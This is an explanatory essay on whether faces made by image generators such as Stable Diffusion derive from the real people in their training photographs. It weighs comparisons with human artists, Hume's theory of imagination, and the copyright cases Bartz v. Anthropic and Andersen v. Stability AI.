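# Are generated pictures derived from real people? The comparison with human artists who draw from observation

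## The argument and the different meanings of "derived from"

Image generators are programs that train on many existing pictures, usually with captions, and then produce new ones, usually from a written request. For the best-known generators, the training set includes photographs of a great many real people. People disagree about whether a generated face that belongs to nobody is derived from the people in those photographs. Many who think it isn't derived from them point to human artists, who also invent faces after years of looking at real ones. Others accept the comparison but draw the opposite conclusion, or deny that the artist and the machine are alike in the way that matters. Much of the dispute is about what "derived" means.

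The painter Lynette Yiadom-Boakye, born in London in 1977, is a good human example for this comparison. According to Tate's *An Introduction to Lynette Yiadom-Boakye*, she first learned by working from life, then realised at art school that portraits of people interested her less than the act of painting. She invents the people she paints, composing them from memories, found images in scrapbooks, her own photographs and, in her words, life "a little bit". Tate's page for younger readers, *Who is Lynette Yiadom-Boakye?*, adds that she never paints from a model and does not call the results portraits. The two accounts are not fully consistent, but on either one, nobody sat for the finished face.

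For the machine case, suppose someone asks Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, for a photograph of a woman of about thirty standing at a window. The result looks like a snapshot of a particular woman, but suppose nobody in the program's training pictures looks much like her. *Elements of Style* (Sobel 2024), a law review article on copyright and generated pictures, traces those training pictures to LAION, an organisation whose largest collection pairs 5.85 billion web images with text.

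These two cases leave out an easier one, in which a user gives a generator a photograph and asks for changes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, mentions changing an image's setting or style while retaining more of its details. If the photograph shows a neighbour, the edited version is derived from the neighbour in any reasonable sense. It is harder to say whether a face generated only from a text prompt is derived from real people.

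### How a diffusion model works

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator. During training, a program takes a captioned photograph and adds random noise to it, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that the photograph disappears. The network, which is essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers, estimates the noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The program compares the estimate with the noise it added, adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the estimate, and repeats the process with other photographs an enormous number of times. When the noise is heavy, little of the photograph remains visible, so the estimate can be good only if the numbers reflect what pictures with such captions usually look like, such as where the eyes sit in a face or how window light falls on a cheek.

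Once training ends, the program no longer uses the photographs. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at every step by the written request, until a clean picture remains. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a network trained on cat pictures, which turns a fresh sample of noise into a cat "that never existed" and another sample into a different cat.

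Stable Diffusion works mostly on a compressed version of the picture. A component called an autoencoder turns each image into a much shorter description and, at the end, turns the finished description back into an image. Descriptions of similar pictures lie close together, and the points between them also decode into pictures. Sobel reproduces a series in which researchers moved in small steps from a watercolour of a golden retriever to a photograph of a bowl of fruit, with a presentable picture at each step. In Sobel's comparison, blending two images pixel by pixel produces "half an orange glued to half a pomelo", whereas blending their compressed descriptions produces a tangelo. In the same way, a point among the descriptions of many photographed faces can decode into a face that none of the photographs shows.

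A network that fitted its training pictures perfectly would be useless for making new ones. Sampling from it would give near-exact copies of those pictures, as Marion and Wu (2026) explain in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*. Generators produce new pictures because their training stops well short of that point, although they do sometimes memorise a training picture, meaning that they can reproduce it or a recognisable part of it.

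Diffusion on compressed pictures remains the usual design, as *AI-Experiment* (2026) notes, but there are others. OpenAI (2025) described the image generator inside GPT-4o as autoregressive. Shirvani's *Image Generation Models* (2026) explains that such a model builds a picture as a sequence, predicting each piece from the pieces before it. OpenAI declined to disclose the method behind its later Images 2.0, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026). The difference matters little here, since autoregressive models also learn from existing pictures.

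### The argument from human artists

Kevin Kelly gives a short version of the argument on the blog The Technium. A generator asked for a locomotive in the manner of Picasso has picked up the patterns common to Picasso's paintings and the patterns common to locomotives, and it renders a picture that fits both. Kelly likens this to a human artist imagining a scene. Both kinds of art, Kelly writes, rely on "ingesting thousands and thousands of previous images". With its steps written out, the argument looks like this:

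1. Human artists build every imagined picture from things they have observed.
2. Image generators also build their pictures from observed things, namely whatever the training pictures show.
3. Any two pictures that come from observed things have the same standing towards the people and things observed.
4. So an artist's imagined pictures and a generator's pictures have the same standing.

Art academies were already teaching something like line 1 in the eighteenth century. The argument depends mostly on line 3, which is easy to leave unstated.

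Line 4 establishes only that the two faces have the same status, not whether they derive from real people. Someone who is sure that Yiadom-Boakye's figures derive from no real person can conclude that the woman at the window doesn't either. But someone equally sure that the woman at the window derives from everybody in the training set has to conclude that Yiadom-Boakye's figures derive from everyone she ever drew and from the strangers in her magazine cuttings. People can use the same four lines to reach either conclusion, depending on which one they refuse to accept.

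The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, defends image generators in its criticism of *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a class action that visual artists filed in California in January 2023. EFF warns that if a work became a derivative of every work it borrowed any aspect from, an artist who copied the way a favourite colleague draws eyes would be in legal jeopardy. That would be a real drawback, but the warning only persuades people who want to keep artists free to borrow. Critics of the generators can also support that freedom and dispute one of the argument's premises instead.

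The argument's weak point is line 3, which is false as it stands. Suppose a painter makes a commissioned portrait of a neighbour and then paints an invented figure. Both pictures are built from things the painter has observed, but they plainly do not have the same relation to the neighbour. The fact that a picture comes from observation therefore cannot by itself determine what it owes to the people observed. A defender can repair the line by requiring that the pictures being compared come from observation in the same way, but the parties dispute whether artists' and generators' pictures do.

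### Four meanings of "derived from"

A generated picture can be causally dependent on real people, and carry information about them, without copying or depicting them. A child's speech can be related to its parents in the same way. The child learns to speak from them and would speak differently without them, and a stranger can often tell from the child's accent where the parents grew up, but the child need not be quoting them or talking about them.

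A person is among the causes of a picture if the picture would have been different, or would not exist, without that person. In this sense Yiadom-Boakye's figures derive from the people she drew as a student, and the woman at the window derives from people in the training set, though removing any one of them would seldom make a visible difference. Many other things also count as causes by this test, including the shop that sold Yiadom-Boakye her oils.

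Carrying information is a stricter condition. A picture carries information from a person if someone could learn something about that person by examining it, as a tracker learns from a footprint. EFF points out that Stable Diffusion's model takes up four gigabytes and was trained on more than five billion images, which leaves less than one byte per image, far too little to hold a face. The model therefore cannot contain copies of every image. But this figure is an average, so the model could still hold a lot about a few pictures and almost nothing about the rest. EFF itself accepts that pictures duplicated many times in the training set can occasionally be reproduced. Sobel points out that an ordinary photo file is also a mathematical representation, so saying that the model contains only mathematical patterns does little to show that it carries no information about people. The woman at the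 window probably carries plenty of information about the photographed women taken together and almost none about any one of them. Something similar is probably true of Yiadom-Boakye's painted figures, though nobody has measured how much information her memory holds.

"Derived from" can also mean that a picture copies expression, an author's particular way of rendering a subject. The expression in a photograph comes from the photographer, not the sitter. If a generated picture copies it, the person who may have been wronged is therefore normally the photographer, and any complaint the sitter has is of another kind. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) gives the usual rule, that copyright protects expression but not ideas, facts or styles. Sobel thinks the rule is too neat about style, since courts do protect some styles. On either account, Yiadom-Boakye would copy expression if she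 reproduced the pose, lighting and framing of a magazine cutting closely enough, and so would the generator if it reproduced a particular photograph. Neither does so merely by having learned from photographs. The legal term "derivative work", a work based on one or more earlier works, belongs under this meaning, but it does not cover a picture only distantly based on an earlier one.

Specialists also conflate information with copying. Some courts have relied heavily on computer science findings about memorisation when deciding copyright cases against AI companies, and *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues for treating the technical and legal questions separately.

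Depicting someone is different again. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005), the philosopher Nelson Goodman observed that "a picture of a man" can mean either a picture that stands for an actual man or a man-picture. A man-picture is a kind of picture, just as a unicorn-picture is, and it need not stand for anyone, just as a unicorn-picture stands for no actual unicorn. Yiadom-Boakye's figures and the woman at the window are person-pictures that stand for no actual person. Goodman also allowed that a picture can refer to every member of a group, as the eagle beside a dictionary entry refers to every eagle. If an editor put the generated woman above an article about women in their thirties, she might stand for all of them, but no more for those in the training set than for those outside it.

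Goodman offered little explanation of why a picture stands for one person and not another, but an experiment by the artist Hito Steyerl helps somewhat. In *Mean Images*, Steyerl (2023) reports finding photographs of herself in Stable Diffusion's training data and then asking the generator for "an image of hito steyerl". It produced an unflattering face, which is tied to her at least by the request. Someone who asks the same program for a woman at a window gets a picture with the same training history, including Steyerl's photographs, but no tie to her. Since both pictures share that history, it cannot explain why only one of them is a picture of Steyerl.

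### From cause to depiction

The main risk in the argument from human artists is that a reader accepts "derived from" in the causal sense, where it is nearly always true, and comes away believing that generated pictures depict real people. A picture can be causally derived from people without depicting any of them. *Composite Portraits*, an 1879 paper by the British scientist Francis Galton, describes a method of exposing one photographic plate to several portraits in turn. With eight portraits and a plate that needed eighty seconds of exposure, each portrait got ten seconds. Features common to most of the sitters came out sharp, while individual peculiarities left little or no trace. All eight men were causes of the result, yet Galton held that it "represents no man in particular" and compared it to what a person with an exceptional pictorial imagination would see in the mind's eye.

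An engraver then made a woodcut of a composite photograph of three sitters. In Galton's judgment, the woodcut happened to look exactly like one of them, a man the engraver had never seen. Galton also said the photograph had favoured none of the three. The woodcut therefore derived equally from three people but resembled one, and only someone looking at it could have found that out. The parallel with generators is partial, because a diffusion model does not average its training pictures. It produces one specific face each time, which may or may not be close to a real one.

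The *Andersen* complaint treats a picture's causal dependence on copyrighted images as proof of copying. As Sobel quotes it, any picture from Stable Diffusion is "necessarily a derivative work" because the program generates it exclusively from the user's words and stored copies of copyrighted images. Even if that description of the program were accurate, it would not follow that the picture is necessarily a derivative work, because the argument doesn't address what the finished picture has in common with any of those images.

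People on the other side make the opposite shift between meanings when they argue that a face that depicts no real person is therefore not derived from any real person. If a woman objects to the use of her photograph in training, showing her a generated face that depicts no one does not answer her objection, because she objects to what was done with the photograph.

People are tempted to equate what caused a picture with what it depicts partly because the two go together in photography. A blurred snapshot of a stranger is a picture of that stranger because the stranger stood in front of the lens. Generated faces often look like snapshots, so viewers interpret them the same way. Steyerl instead describes them as statistical renderings, which no longer record that anything in particular was there.

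Four views recur in the dispute, and they part company over which of these meanings should count:

- On the equal-treatment view, which EFF defends for copyright, people and machines both learn from observation, and neither's pictures are derived from real people merely because of it.
- On the training-source view, a generated picture is derived from the people and works in the training set whether or not it resembles them, as the *Andersen* artists claimed for their own works.
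- On the human-difference view, which Brauneis (2024), in *Copyright and the Training of Humans and Machines*, represents among legal scholars, human learning and machine training differ so much that what the law or morality allows to one settles nothing about the other.
- On the finished-picture view, which is Sobel's approach to copyright, what matters is whom or what the finished picture reproduces, however its maker learned.

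## The case for treating human and machine learning alike

Defenders of equal treatment can cite an old account of imagination, according to which people only rearrange what they have already perceived. If that account is right, an invented face in a painting is derived from real faces, much as a generated face is. Anyone who objects to generated faces for that reason then has to explain why painted ones are acceptable.

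### Imagination as rearranged experience

An early version of the idea appears in the Roman orator Cicero's *De Inventione*, in a story about the ancient Greek painter Zeuxis. The people of Croton, a Greek city in southern Italy, hired Zeuxis to decorate their temple of Juno. He offered to paint Helen of Troy, hoping to capture "the supreme example of female beauty" (Bychkov and Sheppard's translation). He chose five women as models because he did not expect to find everything he wanted in one body. Cicero explains that nature never makes one person perfect in every part.

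Zeuxis's picture was of Helen, whom he had never seen, and not of the five women who modelled for it. Cicero says many poets recorded the women's names, so they got some credit. The story is an imperfect match for an image generator, though, because Zeuxis had his models in front of him and could choose what to take from each. An artist who invents a face from memory is a closer comparison.

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes wonders whether he might be dreaming. Even if he is, he reasons, the things in his dream are like things in paintings, and painters cannot invent from nothing. When they try to paint sirens and satyrs, they produce only "a certain medley of the members of different animals". If a painter did imagine something so novel that nobody had ever seen anything like it, he adds, at least the colours would have to be real.

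Descartes was looking for something he could not doubt and had no particular interest in a theory of art. But his fallback position, that even a wholly invented picture must use real colours, shows how little it may mean to say that a picture derives from real things. A viewer can infer from a painted siren that the painter had seen women and some other animal, but can infer from the colours alone only that the painter had seen colours.

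The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), turned the thought into a general theory of the mind. He calls our vivid perceptions, such as seeing a colour or feeling anger, "impressions", and the fainter ones we have when we remember or imagine "ideas". He argues that the mind's creative power consists only in "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what experience supplies. When we think of a golden mountain, for example, we join two ideas we already had, gold and a mountain.

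We can still imagine things we have never seen. In *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, part of his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume says that he can imagine the New Jerusalem, with its golden pavement and ruby walls, though he has never seen such a city. He has seen Paris, but he can't picture all its streets and houses in their right proportions. He therefore limits the claim that ideas copy impressions to simple ideas, those with no parts, such as the idea of a particular red. He holds that each simple idea copies an earlier simple impression, a view scholars call the copy principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* describes a complex idea as a montage of such copies.

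Hume offers two arguments for the principle. The first is that when we take any idea apart, however grand, we find that all its pieces came from experience, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to produce a counterexample. The second is that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it. Someone born blind has no idea of colours, and nobody can form a proper idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one.

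The copy principle implies less about invented faces than people sometimes think. If Hume is right, a painter like Yiadom-Boakye must have seen the colours in her figures before, but she could still paint a nose unlike any she had seen, just as Hume could imagine a city unlike any he had visited. Hume also says that the materials of thought come from experience, while their composition "belongs alone to the mind and will". A critic of generators may well ask what does the composing in a machine. The more useful point for a defender is that the people who supplied the materials didn't arrange them.

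### The missing shade of blue

Hume then describes an exception to his own principle. Suppose a man has seen every colour except one shade of blue. If he sees all the other blues arranged from deepest to lightest, he will notice a bigger jump where the shade is missing. Hume thinks few people would deny that the man could imagine that shade without ever having seen it. He concludes that simple ideas do not always come from matching impressions, but he considers the case too unusual to make him change his general rule.

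Commentators disagree about whether Hume could dismiss the missing shade of blue so easily. Nelson (1989), in *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue Re-viewed*, argues that Hume included the exception on purpose. On Nelson's reading, Hume meant the copy principle as a discovery about human beings, not a definition, so an exception is always conceivable. Hume can therefore grant this and still claim, without contradiction, that all simple ideas do in fact have matching impressions. Williams, in *Is Hume's shade of blue a red herring?*, holds that the shade does contradict the principle and explores several ways Hume might have dealt with it. *Hume's Missing Shade of Blue, Interpreted as Involving Habitual Spectra* is harsher, suggesting that the case may show that Hume's empiricism "rests on a mistake".

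Nelson's reading is hard to reconcile with Hume's wording, as Nelson acknowledges. Hume writes that the man could raise up the missing shade, and that this may serve as a proof that the rule has exceptions, which is a stronger claim than that we can conceive of an exception. If the man really could do it, the rule does not hold for every simple idea.

Hume's missing shade of blue does little harm to the equal-treatment view, because the man who imagines it still depends on experience. He could not have imagined the shade without seeing the blues on either side of it, which he used as a guide without copying any of them. A generated face that matches none of the training photographs can depend on them in a similar way. The parallel is loose, since Hume's blues lie along a single line and faces vary in many ways at once.

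The exception may help defenders more than the rule does. If imagination could only cut up and rearrange what it had received, a critic could say that every piece of an invented face must have come from somebody. The missing shade, however, depends on its sources without containing a piece of any of them.

### The reductio

A reductio ad absurdum shows that learning about faces from certain people cannot be enough to make a picture derivative of them, in a sense strong enough to give them some claim on it. Painters learn about faces from their parents and friends, from sitters and from strangers on the bus. If learning from people were enough, every face a painter invented would be derivative of the people the painter had seen, which hardly anyone believes.

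The argument uses painters as a counterexample to a general rule, and one counterexample is enough to show that a general rule is false. A common reply is that generators don't learn the way painters do. That may well be true, but the argument as it stands doesn't depend on how generators learn. The rule would be false even if diffusion models had nothing in common with brains.

The argument removes one reason for thinking that generated faces derive from the people in the training set, but it doesn't establish that they don't. A critic can replace the general rule with a narrower one. For example, the critic might say that a picture is derivative of the people its maker learned from when the maker used stored photographs, worked for profit, or drew on billions of pictures. A painter who works from memory doesn't contradict a rule about stored photographs, because the painter doesn't use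 them.

The defender then has to find human artists who meet the new conditions. Stored photographs are not much of a problem, since Yiadom-Boakye keeps scrapbooks of found images and few people would call her invented figures derivative of the strangers in them. Profit is even less of a problem, because professional painters sell their work. Scale is harder to match because no painter has studied five billion pictures, so the defender has to argue instead that adding more sources can't make a picture derivative if a few sources didn't. That is plausible for any one person in the training set, whose contribution usually shrinks as the set grows, but less obvious for everyone in the set taken together.

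The reductio does not need machines to learn as people do if it is meant to show only that causal origin is not enough. To show that generated and painted faces have the same standing, it would need the two kinds of learning to be alike in the respects that matter, and it does not identify those respects.

A critic could also accept the supposedly absurd conclusion that paintings are derived from real people too, and call this harmless. But the critic would then need another reason to object to the same thing in generated pictures.

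### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on a comparison with human learning. Three authors had sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books to train the language models behind its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Alsup had to decide which of these acts were fair use, the US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market.

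The authors themselves argued that training a model on their books was like using the books to teach a person to read and write, and that they were entitled to forbid that training. Alsup accepted the comparison but drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but making them pay each time they reread it, remember it or draw on it in new writing "would be unthinkable". He added that someone who memorised the modern classics and then wrote in a blend of their styles would not violate the Copyright Act.

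The authors also warned that trained models would produce an explosion of competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that "training schoolchildren to write well" would do the same. He added that the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to a market for training licences, even if one could develop.

Alsup held that copying books for training was fair use, and that scanning purchased books was too, since each digital copy replaced a paper copy Anthropic already owned. He did not excuse the pirated library. Anthropic had kept the pirated files as a permanent, general-purpose collection, including books it had decided not to use for training, and Alsup rejected the argument that a later lawful use could justify how the company got them.

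The distinction between learning from a book and acquiring it fits the equal-treatment view well, since a student who downloads a pirated textbook also infringes copyright, however well she uses it. In July 2026 another judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement over Anthropic's acquisition of pirated books. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) describes it as the largest known settlement in a US copyright case. It pays about $3,000 a book for more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC* notes that it settles only the company's past liability for pirated works.

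In Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*, the legal scholar M. A. Smit calls Alsup's use of the comparison circular. Smit argues that Alsup first describes the machine in human terms, as something that learns, and then points out how absurd it would be to apply copyright to learning. Two days after Alsup's ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* explicitly rejected the comparison with schoolchildren.

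The charge of circularity is partly fair. Since the authors had likened training to teaching, Alsup could reasonably answer them on those terms. But they also argued that computers should not be allowed to do what people do, which directly challenges equal treatment, and his answer to that was weak. He distinguished a decision the authors had cited because the AI in that case found existing court opinions and did not write anything new. That difference is a reason to treat text generators differently from search tools, but not a reason to treat them like readers.

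Two features of the case limit how far it supports the wider view. Alsup assumed, in the authors' favour, that the models had memorised their books almost word for word, and still found the training fair. But he stressed repeatedly that nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing copies, and wrote that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. The authors had also conceded that they were not claiming infringement of their right to prepare derivative works. So the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not decide whether a model or its output is derivative of the works used in training.

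### Objections to a right over learning

Some publishers and authors want the power to forbid training on work that anyone may lawfully read or look at. In October 2024, Penguin Random House's copyright notice ruled out any use of its books for training AI. The Authors Guild has lobbied for a law requiring permission. The blogger giovanh calls this power a "learning right" and argues that copyright does not include one. Copyright reserves a short list of acts to the author, such as making copies, and leaves people free to do everything else. Neither looking at a work nor learning from it is on the list, so an author who shows people a work can't withhold permission to learn from it.

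If people needed a licence for every influence, giovanh argues, artists would have to document the source of each idea and skill, and only large corporations could manage the paperwork. But giovanh still considers the artists' underlying complaint legitimate, because companies are using published work to build products that compete with the people who made it.

EFF makes a similar case about pictures. Copyright doesn't stop anyone from making factual observations about a work, and EFF thinks that most of what Stable Diffusion's model stores is either observations of this kind or conventions that nobody owns, such as drawing wavy lines to show shaking. A ten-line summary of a 15,000-line epic is not a derivative work, because so little of the original expression survives. To artists who object that a generator can imitate their style, EFF replies that much of what a model learns about one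 artist's style comes from pictures that other artists made in that style, relying on the same freedom to imitate.

EFF warns that the *Andersen* theory would endanger artists because they rely on that same freedom. A court that narrowed the rules for generators would narrow them for illustrators too. EFF adds that expanding copyright this way could leave control of image generators to companies that already squeeze creators.

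The warning is a strong objection to that theory, since nothing in the theory would exempt human artists. It is much weaker against a new law that applied only to machine training. Penguin Random House's notice mentions only artificial intelligence, and a legislature could write a statute just as narrowly. Possible harm to human artists isn't enough reason to oppose such a statute, so a defender would have to argue either that machines deserve the same freedom as people or that the statute would do harm in some other way, for instance by favouring companies rich enough to buy licences.

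### From works to people

In both *Bartz* and *Andersen*, the plaintiffs are authors and artists who object to the use of works they made. A woman whose photograph is in a training set usually didn't take it, and her face isn't something she made in the relevant sense. A defender therefore has to add several premises to the argument to conclude that generators may learn from people as freely as from books.

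The argument needs a reason for leaving people free to learn from faces. Alsup would leave them free to learn from books because copyright exists to encourage new works, not to shield authors from competition. That reason doesn't apply to a private person, who may not care about competition but may still object to strangers using her appearance. The obvious substitute is that anyone may look at other people and learn from what they see. Someone can study the passengers on a train and go home knowing more about how faces age, and a painter may put that knowledge into an invented figure without asking them. If people can fairly object to being shown or recognised, but not to having taught somebody what faces look like, then the freedom to learn extends from books to faces. But that premise is a claim about what people are owed, which a copyright case can't establish.

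The defender also needs an equivalent of buying the book. Anthropic could make its scanning lawful by buying printed copies, because the purchase covered what it owed the author for the copy. Paying a photographer for a portrait doesn't cover anything owed to the sitter, who may never have agreed to its publication. Equal treatment doesn't remove this difficulty, but it does hold human artists to the same standard. If it is wrong to train a generator on leaked private photographs, it is presumably also wrong for a painter to study them.

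Finally, Alsup pointed out that no infringing copies had reached the public. For faces, the corresponding condition would be that the finished picture doesn't show anyone recognisable. A painter who learned about faces innocently and then paints a recognisable neighbour can't defend the portrait by pointing out that everyone learns from looking at people, and on the equal-treatment view, the owner of a generator can't use that defence either.

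## The case that generated pictures derive from everyone in the training set

Supporters of the training-source view argue that even an unrecognisable generated face derives from the people in the training photographs, because the generator had no other source of faces.

### No other source of faces

The claim that the generator had no other source is correct. When someone asks Stable Diffusion for a woman at a window, three things determine the picture: the written request, random noise, and the numbers that training left in the model. The request contains no description of how a cheek curves or how far apart eyes sit, and the noise contains no information about faces. The likeness to a face must therefore come from the model's numbers, which held no information about faces until training fitted them to pictures. If Stability AI had removed every picture of a human being from the training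 set, including paintings and photographs of statues, the model could not have produced a convincing human face.

The people in the training pictures together supplied nearly all the model's information about faces. This is a stronger claim than saying that real people are among the picture's causes, and a critic can make it without claiming anything about how painters learn.

But the argument only shows that the face depends on the people as a group. If a developer removes all of them from the training set, the model can no longer generate the face, but removing one person usually changes almost nothing. "Everyone in the training set" can mean the whole group or each member, and what is true of the group may not be true of each member. To show that the woman at the window derives from a particular person, a supporter also has to argue that the developer took something from each person, or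 that part of each person's picture survives in the model.

### Goetze's argument from stolen labour

Many artists who protest against image generators call them theft. The philosopher Trystan Goetze defends the charge in *AI Art is Theft* (2024), arguing that developers take artists' labour. Goetze doesn't consider training a heist, because the artists still have their pictures. Goetze also thinks the term plagiarism fits poorly, since generators seldom reproduce a training picture and the line between stealing a style and learning from it is blurry even among human artists.

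The argument adapts the philosopher John Locke's seventeenth-century account of property. People own themselves and therefore their labour, so when they mix that labour with something nobody owns, they come to own the result. An illustrator works with ideas, stories and techniques that nobody owns, and therefore owns the illustration. Like a baker who makes a cake from stolen grain, a developer who trains a model on the illustration without asking has done work, but with material they had no right to use.

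The argument seems to imply that artists also steal when they learn from one another's pictures without asking. Goetze replies that artists share their work on the understanding that other people will study it, but they had no such understanding with companies that collect pictures by the billion. Goetze holds that anyone who wants to use a work in a way that accepted practice doesn't cover has to ask first. Generators also work at a speed and scale that can put artists out of business while large technology companies take the gains.

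The reply is persuasive about the early training sets. Knowing about a practice is not the same as agreeing to it, so the reply does not become weaker just because an illustrator who posts a picture in 2026 presumably knows that a company may train on it.

The labour argument gives little support to people in photographs. A professional model works at being photographed, but a woman photographed by a stranger at a bus stop has done no such work. By Locke's reasoning, the photographer owns the photograph and she owns no part of it. A defender could reply that if people own their labour because they own themselves, as Locke held, they must own their faces too. Perhaps they do, but that ownership can't include a right to stop others from learning what faces look like, because then looking at other passengers on a train would be theft.

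The part of the argument about shared understandings applies much better to people in photographs. Goetze compares training on artists' work with social media companies' use of personal information, which people post to keep up with friends and the companies use to target advertisements. Someone who posts holiday photographs for her friends has the same complaint if the photographs end up in a training set. The woman at the bus stop has a stronger one, because she never shared the picture with anybody. The economic part mostly doesn't apply, since few people apart from models and actors earn a living from how they look.

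Even where the complaint is justified, it concerns how the developer got and used the photographs. Suppose two developers train identical models on the same portraits, one with signed permission from every sitter and the other with none. Both models could produce the same face, and it would derive from the sitters to the same extent, but only the second developer would have wronged them. That wrong would remain even if the developer deleted the model before anyone used it. Goetze writes more about training than about the resulting pictures, and objects that treating generation as a kind of collage would condemn ordinary collages too. The argument therefore gives some sitters a complaint against a developer, but it doesn't show that a generated face derives from any of them.

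### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

The artists in *Andersen* claimed that every finished picture is a derivative work. The original plaintiffs were the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz. Besides Stability AI, they sued Midjourney, which runs an image generator, and DeviantArt, an online art community that had launched a generator based on Stable Diffusion. They alleged that Stable Diffusion stored compressed copies of the training images, but conceded that a new picture is generally unlikely to be "a close match for any specific image" in the training data. Under their theory, this concession didn't weaken the claim, because a picture didn't have to resemble a training image to be derivative.

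Judge William Orrick disagreed in *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023). He found the complaint unclear about what a compressed copy was, since some passages described stored pictures and others described a mathematical process. Even if the artists cleared that up, he wrote, it was "simply not plausible" that every training picture was under copyright, or that every output relied on pictures that were. He also doubted that an output could infringe as a derivative work unless it shared protected material with an original. The artists had cited a case about people playing copyrighted music, in which the court didn't require proof of similarity, but witnesses in that case had observed the copying directly. The artists still had to explain how the copying they alleged took place.

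Orrick dismissed most of the suit, with permission to try again. He let through only Andersen's claim that Stability AI had infringed her copyright by copying her pictures to train the model. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they hadn't registered their works.

The point about copyrighted training pictures barely weakens the training-source view outside copyright law, because a picture could derive from a Rembrandt portrait even though nobody owns the portrait's copyright. The doubt about similarity matters more, because it implies that a picture's origin alone can't make it a derivative work, which is roughly what the finished-picture view holds.

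The artists returned with seven more plaintiffs and a fourth defendant, Runway AI, which they said had helped train Stable Diffusion. They now argued that the trained model was an infringing copy or a derivative work, so anyone who distributed it was distributing their pictures. They quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, who had said the company compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into "a two-gigabyte file that can recreate any of those". They also cited research in which such models reproduced some of the pictures they were trained on.

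In its August 2024 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the copyright claims against all four companies to proceed. Judge Orrick wrote that they could proceed at this stage even if the model held the artists' works only as "algorithmic or mathematical representations". He also allowed the artists' claims against Midjourney over its use of their names and distinctive looks. He permanently dismissed their claims about the removal of copyright notices because they hadn't alleged that any output was identical to a plaintiff's work. He also dismissed the contract claims against DeviantArt, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Orrick denies in part motion to dismiss* (2024).

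News reports called this a major victory for artists. David Hansen and Yuanxiao Xu of the Authors Alliance, a writers' group, object in Techdirt's *The AI Copyright Hype* that it was only a ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a plausible claim, so Orrick had not found that Stable Diffusion contains anyone's pictures. Hansen and Xu go too far, though, when they say courts have consistently dismissed the claim that a model is itself a derivative work. Another judge had called that claim "nonsensical" in a case about language models, but Orrick considered image generators materially different and let the artists pursue it.

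The order also revived part of the original claim about outputs. Orrick accepted for the time being that running Stable Diffusion might necessarily use copies or protected elements of the artists' works, as they alleged. He did not decide whether they would still have to show substantial similarity, which he said depended partly on how the products worked and what they could produce.

Orrick has not yet ruled on the evidence. In February 2026 the artists filed a third amended complaint, which adds proposed classes and covers more datasets, according to MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026). In the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists say the complaint also includes new evidence of copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt. Both sides expect to ask for summary judgment, which would decide some or all of the case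 without a trial. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing was postponed twice in 2026 and is now set for 29 September 2027. Orrick has not set a trial date.

### How much room the model has for each picture

The claim that something of every training picture survives in the model runs into EFF's point about space. With the number of pictures rounded to five billion, the sum is:

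4,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,000,000,000 pictures = 0.8 bytes per picture

A byte is eight bits, so 0.8 bytes is 6.4 bits. Giving each of five billion pictures its own serial number would take 33 bits per picture. On average, then, the model has about a fifth of the space it would need to store a picture's serial number, let alone what the picture shows.

Both inputs are rough. Using the 5.85 billion images in LAION's largest collection gives about 0.7 bytes per picture. A developer may train on only part of a collection, and two billion pictures would give two bytes each. Mostaque's figures leave even less space. A two-gigabyte file has 0.4 bytes for each of five billion pictures, while 100,000 gigabytes of originals works out at about 20,000 bytes each. His remark that the file could recreate any of those images may help the artists' lawyers, but it can't be literally true.

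These are only averages, and a picture that appears thousands of times can get far more space. A famous portrait that appears 5,000 times in the training set would get 4,000 bytes even if training divided the model's space evenly among all appearances, and that is enough for a small, crude thumbnail. But nothing makes training divide the space evenly. Each appearance adjusts the model's numbers towards the same portrait, while a picture that appears once may leave almost nothing specific behind. A model could use 20,000 bytes for each of 10,000 photographs, which would take up only a twentieth of its four gigabytes and lower the average for all the other pictures from 0.8 bytes to 0.76.

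EFF estimates, based on researchers' attempts to extract training pictures, that the chance of a model reproducing any given picture is less than one in a million, and infers that at most a handful of copyright owners could have a claim. But one in a million of five billion pictures is 5,000, so the estimate alone allows for many more than a handful.

The number of pictures in a training set is also a poor guide to the number of people in it. A film star may appear in tens of thousands of different photographs, all of which give information about the same face, while a woman at a bus stop appears in one. A generator might keep a lot of information about the star's face without memorising any single photograph of it. The slogan that generated pictures derive from everyone obscures the star's much stronger claim to be a source of them.

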